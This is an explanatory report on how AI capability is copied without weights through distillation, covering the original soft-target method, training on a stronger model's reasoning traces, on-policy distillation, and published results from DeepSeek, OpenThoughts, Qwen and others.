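# Distillation and cheap post-training: reaching frontier AI capability without frontier weights

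## What does it mean to copy a model's capability without its weights?

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The companies that build the leading systems routinely distill their own models, and nobody objects. Disputes arise because anyone who can pay for a chatbot can collect its outputs and use them to train a student, even without owning the teacher. A developer who cannot obtain a leading model may therefore still obtain some of its capabilities. It is hard to say how much, but it helps to know first what a model consists of and how much of it the owner releases.

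### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a list of numbers, passes them through layers of simple connected units, and outputs a prediction of the text that should follow. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting these weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so that its performance improves. A finished model is a file of weights plus a much shorter description of how the units connect, called the architecture. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, estimates that the file takes up terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Anyone who has the file can run the model, study it and train it further.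 Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to a closed model.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives nearly all of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these token probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Someone reading the finished answer sees only the tokens that were picked.

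In the first stage of training, developers train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. The base model has learned a lot of grammar, facts, code and mathematics, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question.

Post-training covers all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. When a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and teaches it to use tools and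 to write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes a final answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier progress largely to bigger models and more data in the initial training, and progress since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. This shift matters for developers trying to catch up because they can download a good base model for free, and post-training is the stage where they can most directly use another model's answers as training material.

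### What a paying user of a closed model receives

A customer sends text and gets text back, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights never leave the provider. Providers also mostly withhold the reasoning trace and the token probabilities, and a model's usefulness for training another model depends a good deal on both.

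According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Customers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, provide one only on request. Customers still pay for every hidden token. OpenAI also bills for reasoning tokens without returning their text, though its earlier guide, *Reasoning models*, offered a summary on request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning partly to stop others from training on it. Both companies could technically return the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that anyone who runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their raw reasoning, while its hosted models do not offer it.

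Token probabilities have also become harder to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them when the model is reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still run without reasoning, so some access apparently remains there, but only with the ability a follower would most like to copy switched off. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply confirmed that this was the intended behaviour for the 3.x models.

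### The original and the loose sense of distillation

The word "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks or combinations of many networks, which were too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, the three Google researchers wanted to move the knowledge of such a system into a small network.

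Hinton and colleagues proposed treating a trained model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They thought people tend to equate this knowledge with the model's parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model could change form and keep its knowledge. If the knowledge is the mapping, the weights are one way of representing it, and a network with different weights, or of a different size, could hold much the same knowledge. Every method of copying a capability without copying the weights depends on this idea.

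The researchers next noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain a lot of information. A network that classifies images may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. That ratio shows something about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" leaves out. The student should therefore train on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

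In practice the small probabilities are often so small that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a quantity called temperature. A network first computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities *q*:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. At that temperature, hypothetical raw scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot give probabilities of about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 4 the probabilities become about 77%, 17% and 6%, so the smaller ones are large enough for the student to learn from. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards.

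Hinton and colleagues tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, its errors fell to 74. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every 3 removed from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of these errors occurred because the number controlling the student's general tendency to answer "3" was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes without having trained on any. They chose the correction using test performance, which inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, the student had clearly learned most of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for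 images of other digits.

Most people now use "distillation" more loosely. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's language-model newsletter Interconnects, defines the everyday meaning as using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one, and suggests "synthetic data" as a better name. The developer collects answers, usually through an API, and trains the weaker model to predict them. The essay points out that distillation in the technical sense is impossible with API models because they don't expose the information it needs.

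In the original sense of distillation, applied to a language model, the student's loss at each position is −Σ p_i log q_i, where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. In the loose sense, the loss is −log q for the one token that the teacher wrote. Since the teacher drew that token from *p*, the second loss equals the first on average, provided the sampling was unaltered. The teacher's text therefore contains the same information, but less of it per token, and a developer can partly compensate by buying more text. Hinton and colleagues observed that soft targets, which are the teacher's full probabilities, provide far more information per example and a steadier training signal, so the student often needs much less data.

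Collecting more text does not recover everything a provider withholds. If the provider hides the reasoning trace, the student has to learn from final answers alone. A customer also cannot find out what probability the teacher would give to text the student wrote, which some newer training methods require. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) compared three ways to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to stay loyal to the person it acts for: training on a teacher's full replies, training on preferences between the teacher's reply and the student's, and matching the teacher's probabilities token by token. Claude could not serve as the teacher for token-by-token matching because its API does not expose the probabilities. Token-by-token matching was the only method of the three to reduce harmful behaviour by a statistically significant margin, although the result did not hold when a second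 judge re-scored it.

None of these obstacles applies to the owner of the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The student need not be much weaker than its teacher. Interconnects says that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. This is a plausible inference by an outsider.

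### Three routes, and how they differ from theft

An outsider who wants frontier capability without frontier weights has three broad options. The simplest is to train a model, called the student, on text written by another model, called the teacher. Engineers call this off-policy distillation because the student trains on text it did not write. It works with any teacher that answers questions. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using this method. Distillation that violates the provider's terms is unauthorised distillation, which providers prefer to call a "distillation attack".

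The student can also learn from a teacher's scores. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which in practice means using an open-weight teacher or one the developer owns. A closed model can still grade a whole answer, but a single grade is much less detailed feedback than a score for each token.

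The developer can instead start with an open-weight model and, without a strong teacher, add reasoning through a small amount of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers and provides the reward. The limit here is computing power. Interconnects notes that generating the model's own attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace them. The options are also easy to combine, since a small fine-tuning set often consists of reasoning traces that a stronger model wrote.

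Distillation differs from stealing the weights file. A thief gets the model itself, including abilities nobody would have thought to ask about. The thief also gets the model's raw reasoning and full token probabilities, and can run it where the provider can't monitor its use. A distiller gets a different model with its own weights, which resembles the teacher on the kinds of task the training text covered. The distiller must also supply a base model and the computing power to train it.

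A borderline case is using a model's answers to recover its weights. This is possible in principle because each answer contains a little information about the weights that produced it, though an attacker would need a great many answers. RAND calls this model extraction and notes that researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on how feasible it would be to recover a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

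### Why secret weights came to matter

*Securing AI Model Weights* argues for guarding the weights file, partly because it combines everything expensive in building a model: computing power, data, and accumulated improvements in training methods. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a stolen copy costs very little by comparison. The thief needs to know the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

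The rest of the case is about what a company can realistically protect. An engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it, and many employees need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights are one enormous file, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice, and most people who use the model don't need to read the file directly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to know-how and found that know-how is far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If know-how leaks and old capabilities keep needing less computing power, the weights look like the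 best remaining thing to protect.

In arguing for guarding weights, RAND granted that an attacker could reproduce them without stealing them, but assumed that this would take all the computing power, data and expertise that made them expensive in the first place. That seems right for an exact reproduction or an independent effort of equal quality. It is much less clear for a student model that starts from a free base model and another company's answers, and only has to perform about as well on the tasks people care about. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights includes distillation, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. But securing the weights does not protect the text that the provider sells to the public. The case for guarding weights therefore depends on how much capability a follower can get from a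 teacher model's text, its scores or a small training budget, and on how much of the original cost the follower still has to pay.

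## How does a model learn from a stronger model's written answers?

In off-policy distillation, most of the skill goes into building the dataset of questions and the teacher's answers. The training that follows is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### From questions to a trained student

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on this process and published their data. They changed one step at a time, produced 31,600 questions and answers for each variant, and fine-tuned the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. They compared the resulting models on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

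The developer first chooses the questions, or prompts. Guha and colleagues tried 62 sources, including competition archives, online forums and questions written by another model. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Coding questions from two sources led to an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for questions from sixteen. Choosing hard questions instead of random ones added another four to six percentage points. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says such datasets usually contain around a million prompts, and he thinks finding them is now often the hardest part.

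Next, the developer sends each question to the teacher and saves the reply, ideally with the reasoning trace. The teacher can solve the same question in different ways. Guha and colleagues collected 16 solutions per question, so their final dataset of 1.2 million examples needed only about 75,000 questions.

Developers then usually filter the answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run code against tests, and discard replies that repeat themselves or switch languages halfway. But Guha and colleagues found no filter that clearly beat keeping every answer, even the wrong ones. This may be because a solution with a wrong result still contains mostly sound steps, though they did not test that explanation.

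Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on these questions and answers, usually going through the whole dataset a few times.

### What the training loss measures

If the teacher's answer to a question *x* consists of the tokens y_1 to y_n, the student's loss on that answer is

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

with *q* again standing for the student's probabilities. Each term averages out to the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities *p*, which splits into two parts:

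−Σ p_i log q_i = −Σ p_i log p_i + Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The first part is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its writing is and doesn't depend on what the student learns. The second part is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and positive otherwise. Training on the teacher's text therefore reduces the forward KL, even though the developer never sees *p*. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) write in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that a single token from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the forward KL at that position.

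Suppose that only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The forward KL is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.416 + 0 − 0.139 ≈ 0.28 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A developer who has access only to the teacher's text sees a series of sampled tokens. In a typical run of ten, the first token would appear six times, the second three times and the third once. The student's loss is 1.20 nats on either of the first two tokens and 0.92 on the third, so it averages about 1.18. Subtracting the teacher's entropy of 0.90 again gives 0.28.

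The corrections to the student average out in the same way. Each time the teacher writes the first token, training pushes the student's raw scores for the three tokens by +0.7, −0.3 and −0.4, multiplied by a small step size. That overshoots because the teacher doesn't always choose the first token, but over the ten draws the pushes average +0.3, 0 and −0.3, which equals the teacher's probabilities minus the student's.

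Forward KL weights every mismatch by the teacher's probability. It penalizes the student heavily for assigning low probability to text the teacher often writes, and less directly for assigning a little probability to text the teacher would never write. Reverse KL, which developers more often use when the student writes the text, weights mismatches by the student's probability instead.

The loss also gives the student little practice at continuing from its own errors. In training, every prediction follows text that the teacher wrote, but in use it follows text that the student wrote, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Long answers make it worse. If a student had a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of making a slip the teacher would not make, it would complete a 5,000-token solution without any such slip less than 1% of the time. Many slips do no harm,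 and a teacher's reasoning trace often contains false starts and corrections that the student can learn from. However, a weaker model may go wrong in different places from the teacher.

Training on the teacher's text instead of the student's own may sacrifice little accuracy in practice. Piskorz and colleagues trained small Llama models on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using one or the other. The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. The student's own text worked better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. In both cases the student trained on the teacher's full token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't quite match the situation of someone who can only buy text.

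### The imitators of 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT seemed to succeed quickly. In 2023, Alpaca, Vicuna and similar projects fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT-style answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the tech industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered ChatGPT conversations users had posted online and other public collections of its answers, then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

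On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitator followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was wrong throughout. The imitators had learned a confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

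Gudibande and colleagues got a different result from a narrower test. They had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling those in one benchmark. A model fine-tuned on these improved greatly on that benchmark and came close to ChatGPT. So imitation could transfer a skill that the data covered thoroughly, but a modest set of general conversations could not supply everything ChatGPT had learned in pretraining. The researchers concluded that closing the wider gap would take either far more imitation data or better base models, and recommended working on the base models.

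### Why reasoning traces changed the picture

Within two years developers had both, and they could also imitate the long reasoning traces that newer models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed users. Guha and colleagues credit these models with making it possible to train small reasoning models this way.

A training example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, shows why the traces matter. The problem is to find the one positive integer *n* at which a certain minimum value is also an integer, and the answer is 12. A student trained on "12" alone gets one token of instruction about one problem. The trace derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289) for the minimum, sets this equal to an integer *m*, factors 289 to find *n* = 12 and *m* = 145, and checks that 12⁴ + 289 = 145². Each step is fairly easy to predict from the one before, and the same steps are useful in other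 problems.

Learning from a trace also requires less of the student than learning a new fact. DeepSeek's researchers think that base models already have considerable potential for complex reasoning, which training has to bring out. If they are right, the student mostly needs to learn when to use abilities it already has, such as splitting up a problem, trying another approach or checking a result. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

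Still, the traces were not the only reason for DeepSeek's success. Its dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used, and its students started from much better base models. The dataset also concentrated on mathematics and code, and this kind of narrow, thorough coverage had already worked in 2023.

### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek made its dataset in two parts. For the first, researchers took a version of R1 that had been through one round of reinforcement learning, had it answer each reasoning question several times, and kept only the correct answers. Where a simple program could not judge correctness, another DeepSeek model compared the answer with a reference solution. They also removed answers with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This left about 600,000 examples. The second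 part added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, largely from the data for an earlier model. The full dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Producing it took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on this dataset, going through it two or three times. It did no reinforcement learning on these models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME 2024 is a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

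| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
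| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), for comparison | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests. Neither of those models had training in long reasoning, and their low AIME scores show how much that training matters in mathematics. On the science questions, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat every Qwen student, and the 7B student did no better than GPT-4o. These questions require a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning, and a dataset made up mostly of mathematics and code can't add much knowledge to a small model.

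Scores also fall as the student shrinks, and they fall more steeply on harder tests. Going from the 32B Qwen student to the 1.5B one lowers scores by 10 points on MATH-500, 28 on GPQA Diamond and 44 on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with less computing power can compete, concludes from this decline that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad range of abilities. The size gap between R1 and its students depends on how size is measured, though, because R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the second measure, the 32B student is nearly as large as its teacher.

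DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of over five million attempts. This model scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500 and 55.0 on GPQA Diamond. The student trained on R1's answers scored higher on all three, by 25.6, 2.7 and 7.1 points.

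This is a strong reason for anyone with access to a good teacher to start with its answers. But the comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the computing power that DeepSeek had already used to train R1. It also tests only one way of doing reinforcement learning, on one base model. A developer can also use both methods. DeepSeek's researchers expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve the distilled students, but left this for others to try.

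Later students of the same size did better with better data. Guha and colleagues' final 7B model scored 69.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's 7B student in the same evaluation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives scores for a 7B model at each stage of post-training. The model scored 69.6 on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on reasoning traces and 71.6 after all the later stages. On this test, at least, imitation produced nearly all of the gain from post-training. Lambert warns against generalising from such results to the leading open models. For those models, he regards fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, with reinforcement learning contributing a growing share of the final performance.

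### When a stronger teacher stops helping

It is natural to assume that a better teacher makes a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that this holds only up to a point. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified form it is

L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^a + B / D^b)^c

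Here L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher when they predict ordinary text, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *A*, *B*, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The term after the plus sign is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. But the factor *g* grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned alone. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Eventually the second rises by more than the first falls, and the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions are too hard for it to reproduce. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues showed that it depends on the two models' ability to learn, which is only partly determined by their size.

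The same formula indicates when distillation is worth doing. With enough data and computing power, a student trained on ordinary text always catches up with a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's data or computing power is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A follower meets the second condition because another company has already paid for the teacher. However, Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining on a teacher's full token probabilities, so their formula does not directly predict what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished base model on purchased text.

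Experiments with text also show that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues tried three teachers and got the best students from QwQ-32B, even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on another science benchmark. Choosing QwQ-32B over R1 raised the students' average scores by 1.9 points when the teacher answered coding questions, and by 2.6 when it answered mathematics questions. According to Lambert, the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams both had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher was often a surprising, smaller model.

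Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions, repeating everything three times. The table shows some of the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student |
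|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |

A teacher with 4 billion weights did about as well as one with 671 billion. The 7B student did better with Qwen3-8B than with R1, but the 14B student did better with R1. A capacity gap would produce roughly this pattern, since a more capable student can make better use of a more capable teacher. But it does not explain why OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, despite its high score, was a poor teacher for both students. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning from a distant model family is harder for students to learn from.

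One proposed measure of how well a teacher's text suits a student uses two numbers for each token in a solution: its surprisal, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the student gives it, and its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. The measure is the total rank divided by the total surprisal, and lower is better. A token that the student ranks first with a probability of 90% has a ratio of 9.5, and the student learns little from it. A token with a probability of 0.1% and a rank of 400 has a ratio of 58, and is too unfamiliar to the student. The best text contains tokens that the student probably would not have chosen but still ranks highly, such as one with a probability of 10% and a rank of 2, which has a ratio of 0.9. Across the five students, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with scores after training.

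*From Weeks to Hours* (November 2026) offers a simpler rule. A developer asks each candidate teacher to rephrase some questions in at most 100 tokens and picks the one whose wording the student finds most predictable. In the paper's experiments, teachers chosen this way trained the best students. This conflicts slightly with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that the most predictable reasoning traces were too familiar to teach much. The two results may be compatible, because rephrased questions test only whether the student is used to the teacher's language, not how difficult the teacher's reasoning is. Either way, the developer can choose a teacher cheaply without knowing which candidate is strongest.

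Other work confirms the pattern for pretraining but complicates it for post-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining, and that making a teacher larger or training it for longer can make the student worse. Similarly, *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that when the French company Mistral built its small Ministral models, the mid-sized Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1.

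A teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches, so a developer has to try several teachers. The evidence doesn't establish that weaker ones are better. None of these comparisons included a leading closed model with hidden reasoning, so its full traces might still teach better than anything now public. The comparisons do show that a follower can get good results from open-weight teachers, and Lambert suspects that the most advanced models may not matter most for distillation.

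## What changes when the teacher scores the student's own attempts?

A developer who can run the teacher, rather than only buy its text, can also use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempts. This removes the exposure bias that comes from training on the teacher's text.

### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a guide from an American AI company, describes the procedure. The student receives a question *x* and writes an attempt, called a rollout. The developer then runs this text through the teacher, which only computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens after the same preceding text. This takes one pass through the larger model and costs much less than having it write a solution.

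Each token y_t then gets a score, called its advantage:

A_t = log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) − log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

As before, *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. The advantage is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The updated student then writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

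Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL divergence, Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i). Raising the average advantage therefore lowers the reverse KL. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, the teacher's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student's were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The reverse KL is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.208 + 0 + 0.555 ≈ 0.35 nats

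In a typical run of ten draws, the student writes the first token three times, with an advantage of +0.69 each time, the second three times, with an advantage of 0, and the third four times, with an advantage of −1.39. The average advantage is −0.35. Most of the signal comes from the penalty on the third token, which the student writes four times as often as the teacher would.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because a small student usually can't match the teacher perfectly. If it could, both would lead to the same result. Suppose a second student gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Its forward KL is 0.36, worse than the first student's 0.28, because it gives only 5% probability to a token that the teacher chooses 30% of the time. But its reverse KL is 0.24, better than the first student's 0.35, because it chooses the teacher's most likely token 90%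 of the time. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" for this reason. This preference suits problem-solving, where a student needs only one good way to continue.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning most heavily, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer would have marked the whole attempt wrong without locating the error.

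### What the cost figures leave out

The best-known evidence that this takes little compute is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen team further trained an 8B model, which it had already fine-tuned on larger models' answers, in two ways, using only mathematics and coding questions. The table gives the scores, including results on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

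| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results on every test while using a tenth of the GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own dataset, it would cost about $3,600 instead of $36,000.

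Both figures exclude the fine-tuning that produced the starting point. The 1,800 hours also exclude training the teacher, and the report doesn't specify whether they include the teacher's scoring. Elsewhere the report states that distillation needs only a tenth of the GPU hours of Qwen's whole four-stage post-training process, but the table compares distillation only with reinforcement learning on two subjects.

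Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own software. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 of the OpenThoughts examples, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would have taken about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much additional computation. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's answers already exist. The company extrapolated the two-million-example comparison from the earlier trend and did not run it. The initial fine-tuning also used more than twice as much computation as the on-policy stage, or about seven times as much if generating the answers is included.

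Training the teacher takes far more compute than the on-policy stage. Qwen's pretraining data contained 36 trillion tokens. If a teacher with 32 billion weights trained on all of them, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 40,000 times what Thinking Machines Lab used for the on-policy stage. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher avoids having to do this training.

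### Skills transfer much better than facts

Higher scores could mean that the student has learned new facts or that it uses its existing knowledge better. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two.

The "facts" were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. Because the entries followed no rule, a model had to memorise a table to answer questions about it. The "skill" was combining several lookups, either in a chain, where each lookup uses the result of the one before, or in a branching tree, where the model must work out separate branches, keep the results and combine them later. Chains and trees used the same tables and the same number of steps, so a tree required better organisation but no additional facts.

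Tang and Yang first taught four small student models, from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, 20 of the tables and how to follow chains. They then trained copies of each student further to serve as teachers. One teacher learned the other five tables, and another learned to solve trees. A control teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. All the distillation runs used reverse KL on the student's own rollouts.

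Students of the tree-solving teacher solved 79.10% of trees whose shapes had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. Students of the teacher with extra facts correctly answered only 13.12% of single questions about the five new tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. They correctly answered 0.54% of chains made up of such questions. The best model, Gemma-2-2B, reached 32.95% on the single questions, so some facts did transfer.

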